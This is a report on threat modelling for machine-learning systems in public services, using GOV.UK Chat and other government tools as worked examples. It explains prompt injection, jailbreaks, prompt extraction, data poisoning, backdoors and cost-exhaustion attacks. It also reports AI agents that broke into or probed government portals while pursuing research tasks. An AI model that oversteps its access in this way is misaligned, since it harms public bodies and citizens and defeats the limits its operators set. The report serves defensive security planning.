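# Threat modelling for machine-learning systems in public services

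## Threat modelling and the ways public services use machine learning

Threat modelling means working out in advance who might attack a system, how they would do it and what would follow. The result is a threat model, a written account of the system's parts, what could go wrong with each, who could cause it and what the team in charge will do about it. Some parts of government now require this work. *Threat modelling*, the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) standard for its developers, requires it for every system, regardless of size or sensitivity.

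Sehatbakhsh, Daw and colleagues wrote in *Security and Privacy Considerations for Machine Learning Models* (2020) that few government services used machine learning yet. By mid-2026, people in the UK could ask a government chatbot about income tax, and people in Ukraine could get an official certificate by typing a request to a software agent. Services like these have the same weaknesses as other software, plus some that come from the way a model learns and processes input.

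### Threat, vulnerability and risk

A bicycle in a garden shed illustrates the main terms of threat modelling. The bicycle is an asset, something its owner values and wants to protect. A thief is a threat, someone or something that could cause harm. The rusted padlock on the shed is a vulnerability, a weakness the thief could use. The attack vector is the thief's route to the bicycle, here an unlit alley and a side gate. Risk combines the likelihood of the theft with the harm it would cause, so with the same padlock, the risk is small for a child's outgrown bicycle and serious for a courier's.

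A risk disappears if any one of its parts is removed. ProtectUK's *Risk Management Basics*, guidance from the UK police, explains that without a threat nobody exploits the vulnerability, and without exploitation there is no impact. Government Security Group's *Performing a security risk assessment*, written for UK government teams, provides a template sentence for describing a risk. For the shed, it would read, "There is a risk that a thief steals the courier's bicycle by exploiting a rusted padlock, resulting in a week without pay." The template has no separate slot for the attack vector, which is unfortunate because with machine learning the vector is often what surprises people.

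Security specialists disagree about what "threat" means. *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, from the US standards agency NIST, uses it for a harmful circumstance or event and calls whoever or whatever causes the event a "threat source". Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* defines it as an action that can cause harm, and notes that some specialists use it to mean the attacker. In the simplest usage, a "threat" is the person or thing that could cause harm, and an "attack" is what a threat with ill intent does.

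A server can go down because of an attack, an administrator's mistake or a power cut, and NIST's guide counts all of these as threats. Unlike a power cut, an attacker can respond to precautions. A thief who finds a better padlock on a shed may try the window, come back with bolt cutters or move on to the neighbour's shed. NIST calls this threat shifting, and it is one reason why a threat model goes out of date.

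The harm usually takes one of three forms. *Threat Modelling*, which the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) wrote for its own staff, lists them as disclosure, alteration and denial, the opposites of confidentiality, integrity and availability. In a benefits office, disclosure would be a stranger reading a claimant's medical letter, alteration would be a stranger changing the bank account on the claim, and denial would be the system going down on payment day.

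### Shostack's four questions

Most modern threat modelling follows four questions that Adam Shostack, a security consultant who earlier worked at Microsoft, refined between 2006 and 2014:

1. What are we working on? The answer is usually a sketch of the system and of the data that moves through it.
2. What can go wrong? Here the team lists possible attacks and failures.
3. What are we going to do about it? Every item on the list gets a decision, even if the decision is to leave it alone.
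4. Did we do a good job? The team looks back at what the exercise achieved and how much effort it took.

*Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) defends the wording of the questions almost word by word. Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because "building" can lead a team to reopen the whole system, including finished parts that would be expensive to change. "What can go wrong?" lets an executive and an engineer answer together without first arguing over what counts as a threat. The third question does not use the word "fix" because a team may also accept a risk, transfer it to someone else or remove its cause. Shostack's example is a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity documents which nobody looks at again, where the sensible response is to stop collecting them. Public bodies hold a great many such documents and could apply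 the same response.

Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* words the fourth question differently, asking whether the job was "good enough". Shostack grants that this version helps beginners, but worries that it draws attention away from whether a team improves over the years. GDS uses the "good enough" version and answers the other three questions in three sessions. In the first, someone who knows the system explains it while colleagues suggest threats. They score the threats in the second, and in the third they decide whether to block each one, watch for it or knowingly accept it. The team then reviews the results about every two months, and considers repeating the exercise each year or when it plans a large change to the design.

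The likely attackers differ a good deal between services, even within one organisation. For GOV.UK Pay, which handles payments to public bodies, GDS expects attacks from organised criminals who want money. For the GOV.UK website, it expects them from state-backed groups and low-skilled, politically motivated hackers.

Sources disagree on who should do threat modelling. Government Security Group's *Performing threat modelling* calls the work highly technical and gives it to security specialists, with input from the team that builds the service. The Home Office's *Threat modelling* tells engineering teams to do it themselves, "little and often", and GDS also likes to invite user researchers and product managers. The wider group seems better for machine learning, because many threats depend on what citizens write to a service and what staff do with its output, and a security specialist may know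 little about either.

### How a model produces an answer

Machine-learning software finds patterns in data without anyone programming the rules explicitly, according to guidance that ASD's ACSC, Australia's national cyber security centre, issued with agencies from ten other countries. The result is a model, which consists mostly of numbers called parameters. During training, a program runs through a collection of examples, called the training data, compares the model's outputs with the correct answers and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Inference comes afterwards, when the trained model computes an output from a new input.

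A toy fraud model shows the steps. Suppose it looks at two facts about a claim: *x*₁ is 1 if the bank account also appears on another claim and 0 if it does not, and *x*₂ is the number of claims from the same address that month. It computes

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the parameters. Training on old claims that investigators have marked as honest or fraudulent might settle on *w*₁ = 0.5 and *w*₂ = 0.1. A claim with a shared account and three claims from the address then scores 0.8, and if the department has set its threshold at 0.7, a member of staff takes a look. Nobody decided that a shared account should count as much as five claims from one address. That came out of the training data, and anyone who can change the data can change the rule.

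The toy model is an example of what NIST (2025), in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, calls predictive AI. Such a model classifies or scores, so its output is a label from a fixed list or a number. An attacker may push it to the wrong label or learn something by studying its outputs, but cannot make it write text. Generative AI produces new content. The most important kind in public services is the large language model (LLM), which writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. Its output could be sound guidance, false guidance, another person's address or a command to another program.

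An LLM's prompt is the text it receives as input. Besides the user's question, it usually includes standing instructions from the operator and often the earlier part of the conversation. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system also searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt, so that the model can use current guidance as well as what it learned in training. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a set format, for example to look up an address or send an email, and ordinary software carries out the request. An agent is an LLM that chooses its own series of such steps to complete a task.

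Machine-learning systems are still exposed to older attacks. Someone with a stolen administrator's password can still copy the database. According to NIST's taxonomy, machine learning adds new ways to attack a system, through its training data and its inputs, and makes it harder to be sure that any defence will work. Cryptographers can prove some of their methods secure under stated conditions, but no comparable proofs exist for the learning algorithms in common use. Engineers therefore adopt many defences because they seem to work, and a new attack may show that they don't.

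### Four example services

Public bodies use machine learning in many ways, but four types of service cover most of the differences that matter to an attacker.

| Service | What it reads | What it can do | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information chatbot | Users' questions and published guidance | Write an answer | Any member of the public who opens it |
| Letter-reading assistant | Letters, forms and court filings from outside | Label or summarise them for staff | Anyone who can send a document |
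| Risk-scoring model | The details of a claim and records already on file | Give a score that sends the claim to staff or lets it through | Claimants, through what they put on the form |
| Casework agent | A citizen's requests, records and correspondence | Issue documents and change records | The signed-in citizen, and anyone whose text ends up in the file |

GOV.UK Chat is an information chatbot that works only inside the GOV.UK app. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) announced its full launch on 14 May 2026, after a quiet release in which more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) put the app's registered users at 563,000. They have to sign in and opt in before they can use the chatbot. GDS tells people not to give it personal information and filters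 out what they give anyway. The filter will be needed. Under the launch announcement, a member of the public asked for help with an electronic visa and supplied fields for a passport number and an application number, both now blank.

The letter-reading assistant has a counterpart at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most UK benefits. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* describes a pair of tools that process about 25,000 scanned documents a day. They strip out personal details, list people who may need urgent help and sort the remaining post by topic. The department calls them large language models, but they do not generate text. To test whether the label "change of address" fits a letter, the system pairs the letter with a statement to that effect, and the model estimates the probability that the letter implies the statement. Staff then read the original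 and decide what to do. An assistant that also drafted summaries would be generative and open to more kinds of attack.

DWP records that the tools run with "no interaction by the public". Citizens have no screen to type into, but members of the public wrote the letters, so the post is an attack vector open to anyone. Less obviously, attacks could also come through the organisations that supply and run the tools. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues distinguish the people who supply training data, the developer, the provider who runs the model and the user. Here, Facebook's AI group made the underlying model, mainly Accenture staff built the tools around it, Amazon's cloud hosts them and DWP operates them. A threat model that covered only DWP would miss most of these routes.

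DWP also runs a risk-scoring model, described in its *Universal Credit Advances Model*. The classifier assesses requests for an advance, which is money that a new claimant can ask for before the first payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. In 2024–25 DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, or roughly £570 each. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reported that over three years staff had rejected about 7,000 requests that the model flagged as high-risk, directly saving less than £5 million. Because each advance is small, deceiving the model once would gain a fraudster far less than a method that worked every time.

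The casework agent is the least settled of the four types, and the closest deployment is in Ukraine. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026) describes an agent that issues residency certificates on request and sends people a payment link when they receive a traffic fine. It is built on Google's Gemini model and was still in open testing in May 2026. Users of the web version sign in first, and the assistant can check property and business data for them, according to UNN's *AI assistant launched on Diia portal in Ukraine*. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* reports that by March 2026 more than 200,000 people had used the assistant and had obtained some 6,000 certificates, so most of them probably used it to ask questions. Diia.AI produces documents from records, and the ministry does not describe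 it as altering those records. If an agent could change an address or a bank account, an attacker who misled it could redirect somebody's benefit.

A service can also move from one type to another. GDS plans to rebuild GOV.UK Chat by March 2027 so that it can take on "further agentic capabilities over time". If it gains those capabilities, the answer to Shostack's first question will change, and the answers to the other three will need reviewing.

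### Threats to a system and threats from one

*Five Threat Model Diagrams for Machine Learning*, from the Shostack + Friends Blog, points out that "threat modelling machine learning" can mean two different things. One is modelling threats to the machine-learning system, such as someone stealing a model or planting instructions in the text it reads. The other is modelling threats that use a model to harm someone else, such as a phishing email written by a model. AI agents that attack government websites belong in the second group, since the website may contain no machine learning. From here on, this report covers threats to the system.

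Mistakes that no attacker caused are also a separate matter, although official guidance often lists them alongside attacks. ASD's ACSC lists invented output next to data poisoning, which is the corruption of the data a model learns from. It cites a New York lawyer whose 2023 court brief contained at least six cases that ChatGPT had made up, though nobody had attacked the system. NIST's taxonomy leaves such failures out, which seems right for a list of attacks. But a team responsible for a whole service has to plan for them, and Government Security Group treats failures without malice as part of threat modelling.

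A successful attack on a system can make it a threat to others. A casework agent that obeys instructions in a forged letter endangers the citizen whose record it changes, and perhaps other systems that rely on the record. Government Security Group therefore asks teams to consider what a compromised service could do to its neighbours as well as what compromised neighbours could do to it. For the agent, this means listing every system it can write to and every source of text it reads.

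## Drawing the threat model of a citizen-facing service

GOV.UK Chat is a good worked example because the UK government has published an unusual amount about how it works. The main source is GDS's *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record of the kind public bodies use to describe their algorithmic tools. It dates from October 2025, when at most 2,000 people were testing the chatbot for four weeks. GDS has also put most of the code online, with notes in which the developers explain their decisions. Outsiders, including attackers, can therefore answer Shostack's first question, "What are we working on?", in some detail.

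### The parts and the data flow

Security teams usually draw a threat model as a data-flow diagram. It shows people and outside systems, the processes that handle data, and the stores that hold it, with arrows showing where data moves. Dotted lines across the arrows mark trust boundaries, where data passes from a less trusted party to a more trusted component. Teams look at these boundaries first because most attacks have to cross one.

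Behind the app, GOV.UK Chat is a single program. The early design in *Pilot Technical Architecture* (2024) has four processes: one deals with users, one turns questions into answers, one keeps the search index up to date and one exports data for analysis. A database stores the questions and answers. The language model is Anthropic's Claude, which runs on Amazon's Bedrock hosting service in an account GDS controls. Staff monitor the system through an admin site and study the conversations in BigQuery, a Google analytics service.

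To build the search index, GDS starts with more than 700,000 GOV.UK pages, removes the types of document likely to contain personal data, and keeps about 100,000. It then splits those pages at their headings into chunks, about seven per page. The total of roughly 700,000 chunks is close to the original number of pages only by coincidence.

A question takes the following route:

1. The user signs in through GOV.UK One Login, the government's account system, and types a question. The app sends it to the chat program through a proxy, a server that stands in between.
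2. The program looks for fixed patterns, such as an email address or a 16-digit card number. If it finds one, it rejects the question. Otherwise it stores the question in the database.
3. Claude receives the question twice before any answering starts, once to test whether it is a jailbreak (an attempt to make the model produce output its operators forbid) and once to sort it by type, for example as a greeting or a request for advice.
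4. A smaller Amazon model turns the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The index returns chunks with similar numbers, and a further step moves the more current and relevant ones up the list.
5. Claude receives the question, the chunks and GDS's standing instructions, and writes a draft.
6. Another call to Claude checks the draft for unwanted content, such as personal data or political rhetoric. If the draft passes, the program stores it and the app displays it with links to its sources.

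Guidance reaches the chat program separately. Whenever a department publishes or updates a page, GOV.UK's publishing system puts a copy on a queue. The chat program filters the copy and updates the index.

The first trust boundary is between the phone, which GDS does not control, and the proxy. The second is between the publishing departments and the index. The third is between staff and the admin site, where they need a government login and the system records their access.

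The boundary around Claude is less obvious. Whoever wrote the question has influenced the model's output, so the program should trust that output less than its own code, even though the model is in GDS's own account and questions sent to it stay under GDS's control. The output check in step 6 is applied at this boundary, but it is also a call to Claude and can fail in similar ways.

Data also crosses a trust boundary when it is sent to Google. The chatbot's privacy notice, also titled *GOV.UK Chat*, names Google's services, then in the next sentence describes the data as held on systems "only controlled by GDS and run for us by AWS", Amazon's cloud business. These statements cannot both be quite right. Drawing the diagram settles such contradictions quickly because the team has to decide whether to include an arrow to Google.

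Another arrow, from developers to Anthropic, is easier to miss. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, a developers' page last updated in April 2026, suggests that anyone investigating a problem with the checks paste the prompts into Anthropic's workbench, a website for trying out prompts. If a developer filled the prompts' question slot with a real user's question, the text would go to Anthropic, which receives no data according to the privacy notice. GDS may well have a rule against this, but the arrow still belongs on the diagram, with any such rule written beside it.

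### What has changed since the record

The architecture has changed less than the audience, which has grown from a test group of at most 2,000 to anyone who has the app and opts in. GDS therefore no longer chooses who can send questions. *Support GOV.UK Chat*, from February 2026, also describes a web interface that departments use for testing. The transparency record covers only public access, but a threat model needs to cover both.

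The chatbot's scope has stayed the same. GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (August 2026) still describes answers based only on GOV.UK guidance and mentions a character limit on questions. The 2025 record still describes the system fairly well once the second entry point is added.

### Six kinds of threat

To answer Shostack's second question, "What can go wrong?", many teams use STRIDE, a checklist that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999 and named after the initials of its six categories. A team normally applies all six to every part of the diagram, but one part for each is enough to show how they differ.

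| Category | Meaning | Part of GOV.UK Chat | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | Sign-in | Someone with a stolen password signs in as the account's owner and reads old conversations |
| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | Search index | An intruder in a department's publishing system alters a benefit rate, and the index copies it |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise | Question store | A citizen and GDS disagree about an answer from 13 months ago |
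| Information disclosure | Showing data to people who should not see it | Analytics | An analyst's stolen login exposes a medical detail that a user typed |
| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable | Claude | A flood of questions uses up the calls that Amazon allows |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers the attacker should not have | Admin site | A tester from another department gets from the testing pages into the admin site |

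Repudiation, one of the STRIDE categories, is partly a legal matter for a public service. *Pilot Technical Architecture* proposed long-term storage of conversations partly in case of "liability issues". GDS now deletes them after 12 months, which protects users' privacy but also destroys the evidence of what the chatbot told them, and a tax dispute can easily start later than that. Applying STRIDE reveals this conflict between privacy and evidence, but the team still has to decide which matters more.

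### Denial of service and running up the bill

A flood of requests can cause a denial of service. A chatbot that rents its model may fail sooner than an ordinary website, because the model's supplier limits how many calls a customer can make per minute.

In June 2024, when the chatbot still ran on OpenAI's models, GDS's developers considered what would happen if it exceeded its rate limit. According to *Handling OpenAI Rate Limits within the GOV.UK Chat Application* (2024), a "viral moment" or a deliberate attack could cause this. Users would then see an error message, staff would have to switch the application off by hand, and GDS would quickly use up its prepaid credit. The team thought this so unlikely in a closed pilot that it left building an automatic response until the full launch. That was sensible for a pilot with a set number of users, but it would not be for a service open to the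 public.

The lost credit is a separate harm, usually called cost exhaustion. Here the service can stay up while the attacker's questions run up the operator's bill. Suppliers typically charge by the token, so the cost of a question is the sum, over every call to a model, of

(input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)

Answering a question on the route above takes at least four calls to Claude. Suppose these calls cost 2p in total (an invented figure). An account that sends a question every ten seconds would send 8,640 a day and cost the operator about £173. A thousand such accounts would cost the operator about £173,000 a day, while the attacker would pay very little.

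An attacker can also make each question take more energy or time to answer. NIST's taxonomy calls this an energy-latency attack, and the attacker only needs to be able to send inputs. With an LLM, the simplest version is to request a very long answer. Limiting the length of answers works better than limiting the length of questions, which does little because a short question can produce a long answer.

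Some defences make the problem worse, because every extra safety check is another call to pay for and wait for. *Output guardrails* (2024) compared a separate call for each check with a single call that covered them all. The team chose the single call partly because it used fewer tokens and took less time, but it needed a more complicated prompt, which raised the risk that a check would fail.

A cap on total spending protects the budget, but an attacker who reaches the cap closes the service to everyone, which turns cost exhaustion back into denial of service. Limits on each account avoid this as long as accounts are hard to obtain in bulk. For GOV.UK Chat, the One Login sign-in probably does more to keep the service available than any filter on the text.

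GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the system "coped comfortably with demand" in two public pilots. That is good evidence about ordinary use but weak evidence about how the system would cope with an attack. Users asked about 26,000 questions across the pilots, and the thousand accounts in the example above would send that many in under five minutes.

If the chatbot went down, people could still read the same guidance on the GOV.UK website. A casework agent that failed on the last day for submitting a claim would do more damage, particularly if the department had closed the phone line it replaced.

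### NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning

A jailbreak does not fit neatly into any STRIDE category. Someone who gets a government chatbot to write something vile has not stolen data or taken the service down. Elevation of privilege comes closest, but the attacker has gained no new access and has only made the model produce text that it was meant to withhold. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out a NIST taxonomy that handles such cases better. It separates predictive from generative AI, then classifies an attack by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, and by the stage of the model's life at which it occurs.

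Attackers of predictive AI aim to break its availability, integrity or privacy, where privacy includes the secrets of the model itself as well as people's data. Attackers of generative AI can have a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting round the restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its output. Jailbreaks are a form of misuse, and GDS counted 508 attempts in its pilots.

Attacks range from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the system, to black-box, where the attacker knows almost nothing and can only send inputs and look at the results. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical. White-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, but testers use them to find out how a system would perform against the worst possible attacker.

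GOV.UK Chat falls between the two. *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025) explains that GDS made the code public but kept the prompts private, because its own testing had shown that they would give an attacker "a significant advantage". The transparency record names the exact version of Claude in use at the time, so an attacker could rent the same model and practise on it without leaving a trace in GDS's logs. The prompts are also unlikely to stay secret, since one of the attacks in the taxonomy, prompt extraction, gets a model to reveal its instructions, so it is safer to plan as though they will leak.

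The life-cycle stage is either training or deployment. Data poisoning happens in training, while evasion, which shapes an input so that the model produces a wrong output, happens in deployment. A backdoor usually needs both stages, because the attacker plants a trigger in the training data and later includes it in an input. With generative AI, different organisations often run the two stages. Anthropic trained Claude and GDS deploys it, so GDS cannot inspect the training it depends on.

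Capabilities are the most useful part of the taxonomy for a threat model, because a team can put names to them.

| What the attacker controls | Risk-scoring model (predictive) | GOV.UK Chat (generative) |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | People whose old claims are in the training set | People whose writing Anthropic used to train Claude |
| The model's parameters | Staff or suppliers who can change the model | Anthropic, or an intruder there |
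| Material the model processes in use | Claimants, through the form | Anyone who can publish guidance on GOV.UK |
| Queries | Someone who can send many claims and see the results | Any signed-in user |

For predictive models, Vassilev and colleagues also consider an attacker's control of the source code and of the labels on training examples. In the toy fraud model from the previous section, a fraudster can submit strange claims to try to skew the next round of training, but investigators label each one honest or fraudulent. Researchers call an attack that works without control of the labels "clean-label" poisoning.

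According to the table, an ordinary member of the public can attack GOV.UK Chat only by sending queries. Those queries could jailbreak the system, extract its prompt or flood it, but they could not alter the guidance used to answer other people's queries.

The taxonomy is becoming outdated. NIST planned to update it every year, but in early December 2026 its website still showed no successor to the March 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues. That edition has less than a page on the security of agents, which have changed more than any other type of service since it was published.

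### Catalogues of attacks

Two other catalogues fill some of the gaps. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains ATLAS, a public database of attacks on AI systems. It follows the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. Each column is a tactic, meaning a goal the attacker has at that stage, such as learning about the target or getting in. The column lists techniques for achieving that goal. ATLAS adds a sequence to the single attacks described in NIST's taxonomy, which helps a team follow an attacker through several steps, some of which may have nothing to do with machine learning.

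MITRE bases ATLAS on case studies that it gathers with companies and researchers. Some are real crimes, such as one in which two people in China got past the facial recognition check on a government tax system and used their access to issue fake invoices. Others are exercises in which researchers attacked a system to see whether they could. A team that borrows a technique from ATLAS should check which kind of case supports it.

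OWASP, a non-profit whose volunteers write security guidance, publishes shorter lists for developers. The 2025 edition of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* starts with prompt injection (getting a model to treat untrusted text as instructions). It also includes disclosure of sensitive information, "excessive agency" (giving a model more power to act than it needs) and "unbounded consumption", which covers the floods and bills described above. A separate list for agents, from December 2025, adds problems such as hijacked goals, misused tools, poisoned memory and failures that spread from one agent to the next. Volunteers propose entries, argue about them and vote, so the order of the list reflects expert opinion more than a count of incidents.

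A team has to work out for itself which entries in these catalogues apply to its service. "Excessive agency" hardly applies to GOV.UK Chat, which cannot act on anyone's behalf. Another entry on the OWASP list concerns weaknesses in search indexes like the one GOV.UK Chat uses. A thief who copied that index would get 100,000 pages that anybody can already read, but the theft of an index of claimants' medical letters would cause a scandal. The same entry covers both cases, and the harm depends on what the index contains, which OWASP's volunteers cannot know.

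The team uses the diagram to check which attacks in the catalogues could reach the service. For each entry, it looks for an arrow along which the attack could travel. If there is none, the team crosses the entry out and writes down the reason, because a later change to the design may make that reason false.

### What the design rules out, and what would bring it back

GDS does not train any model on its users' questions, so users cannot poison the chatbot's training data by talking to it. Poisoned data could still enter Claude through Anthropic's training. In 2024 GDS's developers considered customising a model on artificial examples for the output checks, but decided against it. The question store now holds up to a year of real conversations, which would make a tempting training set. If GDS ever trained a model on them, everyone with the app would gain some control over the training data.

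GOV.UK Chat also cannot change a record or make a payment, so if someone tricks it, the result is a bad answer on that person's own screen. GDS's plans would loosen this limit. *GOV.UK app*, part of GDS's published roadmap, describes a first pilot of an AI agent for 16- to 24-year-olds looking for work or training. It also describes benefits and driving services inside the same app as the chatbot. HTN's *DSIT partners with Anthropic on AI assistant to help people navigate GOV.UK* (2026) reports that an agent built on Claude will keep track of earlier interactions when people return. GOV.UK Chat already lets people resume a conversation, but in an agent, a hostile instruction that got into the history could remain there until the agent had a task with real consequences.

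The third protection is that the government publishes everything the chatbot looks up, so an outsider could plant text only by breaking into a publishing account or persuading an official to publish it. The filter on the index might not stop such text, because it mainly removes document types likely to contain personal data. The protection therefore depends on who can publish. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) mentions plans to "extend to new tools and content", and some of that content could come from outside government. If a careers assistant read job adverts, for example, anyone who could place an advert could add text to the model's input.

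GDS also plans to stream answers, so that users see the first words while Claude is still writing the rest. At present, the output check examines a complete draft before the user sees any of it. With streaming, a check that ran only at the end would come too late, because the user would already have read the answer. GDS acknowledges that it will have to redesign some of its safety checks.

GDS also planned to start testing ways to offer the chatbot across the GOV.UK website later in 2026. Most people read the website without signing in. If they could also use the chatbot without signing in, GDS could no longer set limits by account, and an attacker would not need a thousand accounts to run up the £173,000 bill.

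## What makes a threat realistic

Checking a catalogue against a diagram tells a team which attacks could reach its service. The list that remains is usually long, and some of the attacks on it are ones that nobody is likely to try. A threat is realistic if it passes four tests:

1. Motive: someone wants the result.
2. Access: that person can reach the system.
3. Cost: the person can afford the attack, counting time, skill and the risk of punishment as well as money.
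4. No easier route: nothing cheaper would achieve the same result.

The last test probably rules out the most attacks. In August 2025, hackers obtained phone numbers linked to Canada Revenue Agency accounts. Western Standard reported that they used a loophole created by a routine software update at 2Keys, a government contractor. While that loophole was open, someone who wanted the numbers had no reason to try extracting them from a model.

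For attackers who want money, the cost test is partly arithmetic. Suppose a fraudster spends *f* on working out how to get false claims past a risk-scoring model, and then *c* on each claim. If a claim succeeds with probability *p* and brings in *G*, the expected profit from *n* claims is

*n*(*pG* − *c*) − *f*

The Universal Credit advances described earlier average about £570, which can serve as *G*. The other figures are invented: *p* = 0.5, *c* = £50 and *f* = £20,000. Each claim earns £235 on average before the fixed cost. A person making a single claim would lose almost £20,000, while a gang would break even at its 86th claim. If *f* falls, smaller attackers can afford to try.

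### Who attacks public services

Claimants have a motive, because the decision affects their own money, and they have access, because they fill in the forms and write the letters. Most of them lack the time and skill to study a model, and leaving something off the form is easier. The exception is an attack that takes little time or skill, such as pasting a sentence from an online forum into a letter. People have already put hidden instructions into court filings. Claimants who do this need not be dishonest. If word spread that certain phrases moved a letter to the urgent pile, desperate people would use them, and the letter-reading assistant would become worse at finding the urgent cases.

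Organised fraudsters can spread the cost of a method over hundreds of claims, and they learn from each result. MITRE's catalogue includes two people who got past facial recognition on a Chinese tax system, and their attack meets all four tests for a realistic threat. They had to get past the face check to issue fake invoices, so they had a good reason to attack the model. By contrast, a gang that can buy stolen identities with clean records may not need to deceive a risk-scoring model.

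Pranksters want something to show other people. Roughly one in fifty questions in GDS's pilots was a jailbreak attempt, so this motive is common enough. Faking a screenshot is even easier, although GDS could use its stored conversations to disprove it. Activists often want disruption, which they can cause by flooding a website without attacking a model. Jesse Hirsh's *The Canadian Government Under Digital Siege*, a summary of a Canadian threat report, mentions denial-of-service attacks by politically motivated groups on military websites.

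An insider who can change a record directly does not need to trick a casework agent into doing it. The main deterrent is the risk of dismissal or prosecution. A dishonest official therefore has a reason to use the agent if doing so hides who was responsible, for example because the log shows only that the agent changed a bank account.

States have the resources for almost any attack, so their motives and the easier routes open to them matter more than their capability. The Record reported that Chinese hackers had broken into 20 Canadian government agencies in four years. A state that can get in by ordinary means has little reason to experiment on a chatbot that only repeats public guidance. An AI casework agent with access to the records of dissidents or officials would be a much better target.

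There is some evidence that naming attackers in this way helps. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) asked practitioners to rate three methods of threat modelling. The two that explicitly considered who might attack scored slightly higher, and the study suggests that this may be the reason. The evidence is weak because the methods also differed in other ways.

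### AI agents as attackers of government sites

Attackers now include AI agents. On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The portal may not have used machine learning, but the case shows that any public service may now face this kind of attacker.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline of the breach based on documents released to parliament. OpenAI was running an agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and the agent's task was to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then got into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients'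 records or other personal information. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised the company's response.

Nothing in the timeline suggests that anyone wanted a breach, so the motive test needs rewording for agents. An agent can become an attacker because someone has given it an ordinary task and the answer seems to be behind a barrier. The agent in the timeline also changed targets when its first attempt failed.

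Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found similar attempts in North America. Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026) describes more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website on 17 June, including a rudimentary attempt to hack it. The agents were looking for school statistics that appeared to match a question in a Google benchmark, a standard test for AI models. The Canadian Press' *AI agent attempted to hack Library and Archives Canada* (2026) reports 899 searches of divorce records from 1905 to 1911, made on 28 May and 9 June. Thirteen of these searches contained attacks. Criminals and spies seem unlikely to want those records.

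Euronews' *Rogue AI agents tried and failed to hack US and Canadian government* (2026) reported that both attempts failed. Canada told Reuters it had no indication of a compromise. Transluce did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, but considered the tactics consistent with activity that others had traced to the company.

For human attackers, AI mainly changes the resources an attack requires. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested whether OpenAI's models could break into a simulated company network on their own. The network's designers had done threat modelling and had not deliberately planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All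 12 Tests* (2026).

GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 a run, according to the institute's blog post on the test. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The researchers had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A real attack on a well-defended department would probably cost more. But even at a hundred times the median, it would cost $16,800, which a small gang could raise.

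In the fraud example, cutting *f* from £20,000 to £200 would make even a single false claim profitable, by £35 on average. AISI tested break-ins to a network, so its figures do not show that deceiving a risk-scoring model has become this cheap. The figures still make it unwise to dismiss an attack just because it used to need an expert.

Attackers may not have to wait long for models without safeguards. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes an AISI analysis in which open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed closed ones in cyber skills by four to seven months. Open-weight models also cost much less to run. The analysis covered progress up to February 2026, and AISI cautions that it does not predict whether open models will match the larger jumps since then.

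Criminals already use AI tools against governments. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* describes a breach of Mexican government agencies that exposed about 150 GB of data, in which attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to automate parts of the work. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

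AI makes attacks on models easier, but it also makes simpler attacks easier, so attacks on models will not necessarily become more common. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta gained access to real systems during security tests. Most used basic methods such as reusing exposed login details, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. A department with weak passwords should expect AI agents to try those before more complex attacks.

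### Attacks in the laboratory and in practice

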